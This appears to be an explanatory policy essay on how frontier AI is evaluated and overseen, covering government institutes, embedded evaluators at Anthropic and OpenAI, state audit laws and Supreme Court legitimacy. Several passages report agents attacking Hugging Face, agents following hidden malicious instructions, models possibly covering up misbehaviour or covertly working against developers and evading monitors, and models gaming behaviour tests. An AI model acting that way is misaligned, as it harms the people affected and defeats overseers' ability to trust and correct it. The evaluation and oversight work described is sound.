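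A law giving the institute a "statutory footing" could protect only its existence and freedom to publish, add a right to see models before release, or make the institute a regulator that can block them. The business committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. That is a reason to keep the institute as a verifier and give the power to stop a release to someone else.

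The business committee's report also contains the best arguments for keeping cooperation voluntary. Voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff made the institute's work possible, and a law could damage either. A developer that now provides a version of its model without safeguards, and engineers to explain it, might start sending only what the law requires. Most leading developers are also in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could require companies to give the institute access as a condition of selling in Britain, but the British market is smaller than the EU's, and a company might release its model in Britain late or not at all.

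The government has moved away from legislation and partly back again. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government would bring forward an AI bill. By April 2026 Narayan was answering that existing regulators should deal with nearly all AI where people use it, with the institute supplying evidence about risks. In September, after the summer's incidents, Narayan wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Its formal reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. Campaigners complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, that no reply had appeared. Business Quarter reported that month that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

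### Does having no power keep an evaluator trusted?

The British institute is the better evidence that a testing body with no power to punish can win trust. Developers cooperate with it, MPs who want tougher laws praise it, and the prime minister quotes it. But this goodwill has not yet been tested much, because the institute's best-known finding did OpenAI little harm. The institute wrote that the Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and it published after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale. The immediate work fell to the organisations that have to defend themselves.

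Evaluators' findings have had consequences for developers on a smaller scale. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome findings like that. The same month, CAISI published a harsher evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The measurements may be sound, but an evaluator doesn't need independence to criticise a foreign company that its government also wants to criticise. It would be more convincing if CAISI published a finding that delayed an American developer's launch and the developer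 then invited CAISI to test its next model.

The US centre never had the power to fine anyone, but that did not protect it from political pressure. Within three years it was renamed twice, lost two directors in a matter of months, stopped publishing and came under closer White House control. The most likely reason is that its work became important to politicians. Testing models before release can affect which ones the government treats as dangerous, and politicians care about that whether or not the tester can issue fines.

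So far, the two institutes seem to differ mostly in how their governments have treated them. A British government that disliked the UK institute's warnings could cut the institute's budget or replace its directors, since the institute currently has no legal protection against either.

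## Private AI evaluators, from company invitation to state licence

Most private evaluators depend on developers' cooperation as much as the British institute does. Some are non-profits, like METR, and others are businesses, like the consulting firm Accenture. None can fine a developer or order it to hand over a model, so for now they see only what a company agrees to show them. The Illinois audit law will change that somewhat from 2028.

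### Evaluation by invitation

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a developer that allows in outside evaluators normally does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when the assessment happens.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied on one of the more generous access arrangements. Each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering), and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR assessed whole companies and did not tie the exercise to product launches. That makes sense because a model can do damage inside a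 company before it goes on sale.

Companies also benefit from inviting evaluators in. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which a developer would much rather learn about from an invited evaluator than from an attacker.

But the company also chooses its evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. The same day, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access". The company may have had a good reason for preferring METR, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether it wanted to avoid a difficult examiner. The refusal also weakens the British government's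 claim in May that its institute had engaged with every frontier company.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. His essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), describes a team with "ongoing, employee-like access" that would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a vaguer promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

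Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic can't publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors or competitors, but it can show that information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. A good embedded evaluator should also notice things that nobody thought to put in a briefing.

The first team arrived at Anthropic in October. Its six members, all METR employees, received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

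Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should understand how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward fit for the last of these. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm, and that it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is a big company and could presumably survive losing one client, but the people there who run the project may still want Anthropic to renew it.

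Outside experts have proposed further requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships with the companies they examine, and that terms of engagement be standardized so a developer can't shop around for a friendly auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, and says auditors should choose their own measurements instead of just checking the company's. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

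Neither company's September pledge settled these points, and the talks that followed soon ran into trouble over publication.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

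The companies worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. Two proposed safeguards were to have company employees observe the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an engineer will probably say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would also make it harder to compare developers, in a field that already has few qualified people.

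The fear of leaks has some basis, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A harder problem is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at programming but also more likely to hide its mistakes. An evaluator could not properly explain the hidden mistakes without giving competitors a hint about the programming gains. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

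Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the story by defending cuts that protect confidential information. Two days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company has no veto over METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive material. METR can therefore always publish its conclusions, though perhaps without the evidence for them.

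On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's account of its terms. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

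The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need logs or a signed statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused to give a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, but it also makes remarks that nobody has written down the hardest to publish, and embedding is supposed to pick up those remarks.

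Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he thinks the four evaluators are good choices. He also thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI is offering access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on each project's needs, which is less than an employee would have. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it examines has an unusual conflict of interest.

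### METR's investigation of OpenAI

METR has done more of this work in public than the others, so it is the best case for judging whether an invited evaluator can be independent. In August 2026 it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together when they attacked Hugging Face.

The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI (prepaid use of the company's models), according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This is a little uncomfortable technically as well as financially, because a model might misread a related model's behaviour in ways that a different company's model would not. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. Nothing suggests that this happened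 in the Hugging Face inquiry, but checking part of the analysis with a competitor's model would be a sensible precaution.

METR takes no money from frontier developers, but it does accept access and credits, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that refusing cash while accepting credits doesn't make an evaluator independent, because credits are the main thing these companies sell. METR could have paid the $400,000 bill itself, since that is less than 1% of the around $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to mid-August. But it could not have bought OpenAI's permission to look at internal records, so it depends on the company mostly for access.

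Gyges also links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that more recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR but admits he can't prove it.

Other critics focus on personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Some people at METR have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. METR has disclosed that some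 of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing their models. The timing helps, but it doesn't remove the appearance of a conflict, which financial auditors' independence rules also try to prevent. The point about expertise is stronger, because METR would struggle to find qualified staff if it hired only people with no friends in the industry. But it could keep staff with close ties to a company off that company's cases, and say publicly when it has done so.

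METR is also limited by its size. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. He thinks a group that small could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's ties to AI companies are less worrying because it has sometimes criticised those companies in its reports. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models, and METR criticised those reports three times in 2026.

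In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research (AI doing the work of developing better AI) in Anthropic's February report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

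In October METR reviewed the part of the August report about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The third disagreement, in November, is the most instructive because it depended on documents the public has never seen. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded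 two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this criticism without access to the private report, so it is good evidence that deep access is worth having.

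On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the estimate. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

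That is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research would help anyone trying to do the same, and faster progress everywhere is one of the dangers METR was studying. METR was also free to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another expert would have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

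Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, competing companies can copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry can join the argument, and people can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly. Cotra thinks METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, although METR published its methods without its prompts or code. The November assessment was much further from it.

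Five days after METR's November publications, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the disclosure, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

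### Four levels of assurance

When a company announces that an independent auditor has examined it, the auditor may have spent a fortnight with one model or a year with the run of the building. Miles Brundage and his many co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what evaluators were already doing in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
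- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor also looks at risks across the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both directions, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

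The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, for instance, an auditor would have to be confident that the company was not running an undisclosed model elsewhere, and today's auditors have no reliable way to establish that.

METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because it used private documents to answer a question about the whole company. It still does not prove that Anthropic hid nothing. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are harder to classify. Apollo has deep access, but because of the rule on conversations with employees, some of what it can publish depends on what OpenAI formally states.

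The levels would be most useful for stopping companies from presenting a light audit as a thorough one. The paper also argues that an audit's findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. It recommends combining periodic deep reviews with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. The proposal calls for some caution because its co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would get more work if it were widely adopted. However, the paper also proposes restrictions on auditors that would inconvenience its own contributors, such as the waiting periods.

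### Audits and licences under state law

Illinois has gone furthest in taking the decision away from developers. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Anthropic supported the bill, according to The Decoder.

Under this law, a developer can't give up audits because an auditor was critical. It might still switch to a more lenient auditor if it chooses and pays the auditor itself, as companies normally do with financial audits. The auditors will only verify, so any punishment after a bad report has to come from the state. Yearly audits are also poorly suited to the industry's pace, because a developer can release several models between audits. The Illinois law would work better if a serious incident triggered an extra review.

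California took a different route with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. The first, SB 813, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The second, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A public agency therefore decides who is qualified, but hiring an IVO is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad finding can avoid one by not hiring an IVO.

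An optional scheme can still gain force if someone with enough influence insists on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits of the AI they buy and clarify which AI risks companies must insure against. California is well placed to require such audits. Its agencies already have access to Anthropic's Claude, and it has recently tightened its oversight of AI companies that want state contracts. If it required a report from a certified IVO for these contracts, developers would have a commercial reason to get one.

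Certification would also help an evaluator answer critics who question its qualifications. At present, METR can point only to the companies' judgment that it is qualified, while an IVO could point to a public agency's. The agency could presumably also withdraw certification, but that threat would improve the evaluator's work only if the agency checked it, and state governments mostly lack the expertise to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a separate "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that has regulated American financial auditors since the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

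### One national system or several

AI companies' main objection to state laws is that the rules differ from state to state. Illinois has a compulsory audit, California has optional verifiers and Connecticut has a pilot scheme. A developer that sells the same model in all three states could have to pay different auditors to check it against different criteria. A company the size of OpenAI could afford this more easily than a small developer, but conflicting criteria would be a nuisance for both. The states could remove much of the problem by accepting each other's audits, because the evidence would be largely the same.

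The governors don't claim that state law is the ideal solution. Pritzker said Illinois had to act because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", and Newsom called for national regulation when he signed California's laws. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER AI Act and a draft Great American AI Act, and some bills would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. None of these looks imminent, and Curi described a general consensus in September that Washington was unlikely to act quickly.

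The White House would prefer the industry to police itself, which it could do through a standards body run by the developers. These competitors would have to agree on common tests, and a White House official told Curi that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything". Even if they did agree, they would control the body and could keep the tests easy, which is also the weakness of evaluation by invitation.

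Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory testing of models by qualified third parties for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, The Decoder reports. He wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Private evaluators would do the testing and the agency would enforce the results, so a bad finding would have consequences.

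### The risk of false reassurance

Critics of the whole approach worry that audits will make people feel safer than they should. Gyges calls the arrangement between Anthropic and METR a "fig leaf". *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence.

Cotra's version of this worry is more specific, and it is harder to dismiss because she works for an evaluator. An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and she thinks AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. The available tests have problems too, as a model may score well on a test of good behaviour because it was trained to pass that kind of test. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish their findings than certify that a company is safe.

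If she is right, a state licence could make matters worse. An official certificate looks more authoritative than a blog post by METR, but licensing the evaluator does not improve the tests. A voter who reads that a licensed verifier has approved a model will probably not ask which assurance level it reached.

Some claims are much easier to check, however. An auditor can consult records to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, had its monitoring switched on and reported incidents on time, and who could copy the model's weights. States could start by licensing verifiers to answer these questions, and require every report to list the risks the auditor had no good way to measure.

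## How the US Supreme Court gets obeyed and loses support

An AI oversight body that cannot force a powerful company to comply has the same problem the US Supreme Court has long had with presidents, Congress and the states. The Court has no police force and no money of its own. Dodson (2025), in *The Supreme Court and Public Opinion*, argues that it therefore needs the public's affection to stay independent of Congress, which funds it, and the president, who enforces its rulings.

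Political scientists have measured the public's affection for the Court for decades. They know much less about whether such affection makes people obey rulings, and some of the most useful research on that question comes from Germany.

### A reservoir of goodwill

The best-known explanation of the Court's standing comes from the political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, who built on Easton's idea of diffuse support. Gibson compares this support to loyalty between friends, which usually survives one disappointment but may not survive five. On *Common Law Co-Counsel*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, he described legitimacy as "the suspension of a quid pro quo". People who see an institution as legitimate stop asking whether each decision benefits them.

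On this theory, people learn the loyalty young, together with democratic values such as respect for the rule of law. Paying attention to the Court then strengthens that loyalty, an effect Gibson and Caldeira call positivity bias. People who hear about a ruling they dislike also see the robes, the raised bench and the deference that others show the justices. Gibson thinks these symbols are powerful because people absorb them without noticing and so don't question them.

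*Bush v. Gore*, the December 2000 ruling that ended the Florida recount and made George W. Bush president, was a hard test of the theory. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*, surveyed Americans in early 2001 and found that the Court had lost little if any legitimacy, even among African Americans. People who disliked the ruling tended to think less of the Court. Gibson and his colleagues concluded that this was mostly because people already loyal to the Court judged the ruling more kindly, though that is difficult to establish from a survey taken after the ruling.

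Approval polls fit their account. In Gallup (2026), a table of the pollster's results since 2000, approval of the Court was 62% shortly before the election, 59% in January 2001 and 62% again by June. But a national average could hide losses among Democrats if approval rose among Republicans. On the podcast, Gibson said the ruling had increased the Court's legitimacy, including among Democrats, but the 2003 paper supports only the weaker claim that the ruling did little or no harm.

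### Three questions about the Court

To measure diffuse support, Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, asked people whether they agreed with three statements. In substance they were:

- If the Court started making a lot of decisions that most people disagreed with, it might be better to do away with it.
- Justices who consistently make unpopular decisions should lose their positions.
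- The Court should be less independent, so that it listens more to what people want.

Disagreeing with a statement counts as support. The statements concern the Court's existence and independence, so someone who is furious about a ruling can still give three supportive answers. Gibson often reports the share of people who give no supportive answers. That share includes people who neither agree nor disagree, so it is much larger than the share who want to abolish the Court.

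A pollster could easily adapt the questions for an AI regulator, for example by asking whether the regulator should lose its power to block models if it kept blocking ones people wanted to use.

### The rival view

In *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (2012), Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston doubt that loyalty to the Court is so independent of winning. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the Court was conservative, so they expected any ideological unhappiness to come from liberals, and they found little sign that it affected legitimacy. Bartels and Johnston argue that the Court's record was mixed enough for a reasonable person to see it as conservative, moderate or even liberal, so researchers had to compare people's own politics with their perception of the Court's. When they made that comparison, people who disagreed with the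 Court ideologically tended to see it as less legitimate.

For a long time it was hard to tell which side was right, because both liberals and conservatives won often enough to stay content. Gibson estimates that liberals won nearly half the time before 2020. He also accepts that repeated defeat can reduce loyalty, so the two sides disagree about how much losing it takes. African Americans strongly supported the Court after its rulings against segregation, he says, but a series of later decisions against their interests undermined that support.

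Amy Coney Barrett's arrival in 2020 gave conservatives a 6–3 majority, which created a better test. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) asked members of the public about the issues before the Court and compared their answers with the rulings. It found that the Court had become much more conservative than the public since 2020. A later replication, *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, cautions that the measured jump covered a single year and could have been temporary. The 2022 study also found that many people underestimated how conservative the Court was, and that this made them less likely to want to change it.

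### What Dobbs did to support

In June 2022, the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a constitutional right to abortion since 1973, and left abortion law to the states. Gibson ran a survey the month after this decision, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and WashU's *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk* gives the early results. Of the respondents, 62% disapproved of the decision. The share willing to do away with the Court had risen 7 percentage points to 19%, and another 33% were unsure.

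His surveys from before and after the ruling show how unusual this was:

| Survey | Gave no supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020, after Barrett's confirmation | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

Barrett's confirmation was bitterly contested and came just before a presidential election, but it did not change support for the Court. Support dropped sharply after *Dobbs*. Gibson's *Losing Legitimacy* (2024) attributes the damage partly to the moral weight that many people give to abortion and partly to the Court's turn to the right since 2020. Gibson told his university that the problem is sustained losing, not losing by itself.

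The small improvement by February 2023 was not statistically significant, so support was probably still down more than seven months after the ruling. However, Gibson interviewed different people each time and so could not track how any individual's view changed.

He also looked for signs of recovery. According to the theory of "values-based regeneration", anger at a ruling fades and people's democratic values then pull them back towards the Court. In 2023 those values were closely tied to support for the Court. Adding them to Gibson's statistical model of support raised the share of variation it explained from 26% to 44%, and people's opinion of *Dobbs* no longer had a clear separate effect. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured the same values straight after the ruling. People may also have absorbed *Dobbs* into a lower general opinion of the Court and stopped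 thinking about the case.

Matthew Levendusky and colleagues had the panel data that Gibson lacked. They interviewed about 1,200 voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in eight waves from 2020 to 2023, and combined the results with 18 national surveys going back to 2005. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Politicians in Robes'* (2024), an account of their paper in *Science Advances*, party had only a weak effect on views of the Court's legitimacy for most of that period. In 2022 Democrats began to see the Court as less legitimate and Republicans as more so, and the gap remained in 2023. Democrats had also become more willing to reduce the Court's powers.

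Levendusky's team found that democratic values no longer protected the Court as they once had, which seems to contradict Gibson. His supplementary results may explain part of the difference. Democratic values accounted for 42% of the variation in support for the Court among people who strongly approved of *Dobbs*, but only 19% among those who strongly disapproved. These values may protect the Court least among the people it has just angered, whose support it most needs to keep.

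The Annenberg centre's national surveys show trust in the Court falling from 68% in 2019 to 46% in 2022. *Dobbs* does not explain the whole decline, because much of the fall in approval came before the ruling. Marquette Law School Poll (2022) put approval at 66% in September 2020 and 49% a year later. Approval recovered to 54% by March 2022, then dropped to 44% in May, after a draft of *Dobbs* leaked, and to 38% in July.

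### When both parties think they are losing

The most recent fall in the Court's approval came from Republicans rather than Democrats. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans approved of the Court's work in July 2026. Republican approval had dropped from 79% to 58% in under a year, after the Court rejected President Trump's legal basis for his tariffs and struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship. Democratic approval stayed at around 12%. Republican approval fell even though the Court also issued rulings that Trump welcomed in the same term, including one on dismissing members of independent agencies.

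Other pollsters find higher approval of the Court. Marquette Law School Poll's *National approval of Supreme Court now at 47%* (2026), published in August, puts approval 14 points above Gallup's figure. Nearly everyone in the Marquette poll chose a side, while 5% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion, but this explains only a little of the gap. Like Gallup, Marquette University (2026) shows support falling, with Republican approval down from 84% in February 2025 to 74%. More worrying for the Court, most Republicans in the August poll thought it rarely or never sided with Trump, while three-quarters of Democrats thought it did so often or fairly often.

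Gibson's theory depends on people noticing that they win some cases. If each side remembers mainly its defeats, a court could rule for each about equally often and still disappoint both. An AI regulator could face the same problem if developers noticed only its penalties and safety campaigners noticed only its approvals.

Job approval is closer to specific support than to diffuse support, so the 2026 figures don't establish that legitimacy has fallen again. But Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, used surveys and experiments to show that specific support reliably predicts how legitimate people consider the Court. They think it is unclear whether legitimacy will recover while the parties see the Court so differently.

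### From opinion to obedience

None of these surveys measured compliance. Gibson predicted in 2022 that the Court's ability to get its decisions obeyed would be at risk and that officials would devise ways around them. *Dobbs* was a poor test of this prediction because it removed a limit on what states could do, so no government had to give up a policy it wanted. The rulings on tariffs and citizenship were much better tests because they required a president to stop doing things he cared about, but an approval poll can't show how fully his administration obeyed.

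Losing public support can also hurt a court that everyone still obeys. Gibson found that nearly two-thirds of Americans would replace the justices' life terms with fixed ones, and elected politicians could use that support for fixed terms to reduce the Court's independence. For a new AI regulator, this is probably a more realistic danger than defiance, because a legislature can cut the regulator's budget or narrow its mandate much more easily than it can restructure the Supreme Court.

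The German Federal Constitutional Court can strike down laws, but it also depends on politicians to carry out its rulings. Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), explains why they usually do. If the court strikes down a law that the government likes, the government could delay complying or pass a new law that keeps most of the old policy. It would lose votes for this only if enough people found out and the public supported the court enough to mind. Where both conditions hold, politicians obey because they fear a backlash, so a backlash rarely happens.

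Vanberg's book begins with a 1995 ruling that displaying a crucifix in the classrooms of ordinary state schools violated the constitution. Anyone could see whether a school had taken its cross down, so the second condition was met. But many Bavarians opposed the ruling, and Bavaria passed a law that kept crosses in classrooms unless a parent objected for serious reasons. When the public sides with the government, evading a ruling does the government little harm, even if everyone can see the evasion.

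Judges can anticipate which orders politicians would ignore and avoid issuing them. Vanberg found that public opinion, the interests of the governing majority and the transparency of the political environment strongly influenced the court's decisions. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence of a court's strength. Similarly, if companies always accept an AI evaluator's recommendations, the evaluator may be persuasive, or it may have learned to avoid recommendations they would reject.

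The theory also implies that a panel like the one proposed in *Who Can Say No?*, which would rely on publicity to influence AI companies, could work only if the public knew of it, trusted it and could tell when a company had ignored it. Customers would notice if a developer ignored an order to withdraw a model from sale, but they couldn't tell whether it had obeyed an order to improve its monitoring of the agents it uses internally. Someone with access would have to check and be free to publish the findings.

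### Public hearings

Courts can draw attention to their cases by holding public hearings, so that more people learn what is at stake and may notice later if the government ignores the result. Krehbiel (2016), in *The Politics of Judicial Procedures*, studied the public oral hearings that the German court holds in some of its cases. He built a mathematical model of when a court worried about evasion would hold a hearing, and how hearings would relate to its decisions. He then tested the predictions on the German court's cases from 2000 to 2013 (dates from Krehbiel 2018, *Replication Data*).

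The results supported his argument that the court uses hearings strategically, to make the public more aware of cases in which politicians might not comply. They don't show that a hearing makes a government more likely to obey. A simple comparison of cases with and without hearings couldn't show this either, because if judges hold hearings when they expect trouble, those cases will include more reluctant governments.

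Gibson favours openness for a different reason. He would put cameras throughout the Supreme Court building so that viewers would see the symbols of law as well as the arguments. His interviewer, the law school dean Risa Goluboff, wondered whether the Court's distance from ordinary politics was part of its appeal, and whether exposure might destroy it.

An AI oversight body has little mystique to lose, so it has less reason than the Court to avoid cameras. Its main difficulty would be protecting trade secrets and information useful to attackers. The EU's procedure for AI fines does this through written replies and confidential files, which protect the company but give the public little to watch. A regulator could still hear the sensitive evidence in private, then hold a public session on what it had ordered and the deadline for complying.

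### How an expert agency differs from a court

The Supreme Court built up its goodwill over generations, and no AI oversight body is more than a few years old. Expertise may partly make up for this. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, a study of who should judge social media content, Republicans rated expert panels as more legitimate than panels of ordinary people. Democrats and independents rated the experts even higher than Republicans did. This suggests that expertise adds some legitimacy across party lines, though judging posts is very different from keeping a popular model off the market.

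Later events can also expose an agency's mistakes more clearly than a court's. People will argue for decades about whether a constitutional ruling was correct, but if a regulator approves an AI model and someone then uses it to help attack a power grid, nearly everyone will agree that the regulator failed.

Unlike a court, which hears disputes that others bring, a regulator mostly chooses whom to investigate, so its choice of targets can look political even if it handles each case fairly. It also deals with the same few companies repeatedly. A developer that loses every time has no more reason for loyalty than the liberals Gibson describes, so a regulator should publish decisions in a company's favour as prominently as its penalties.

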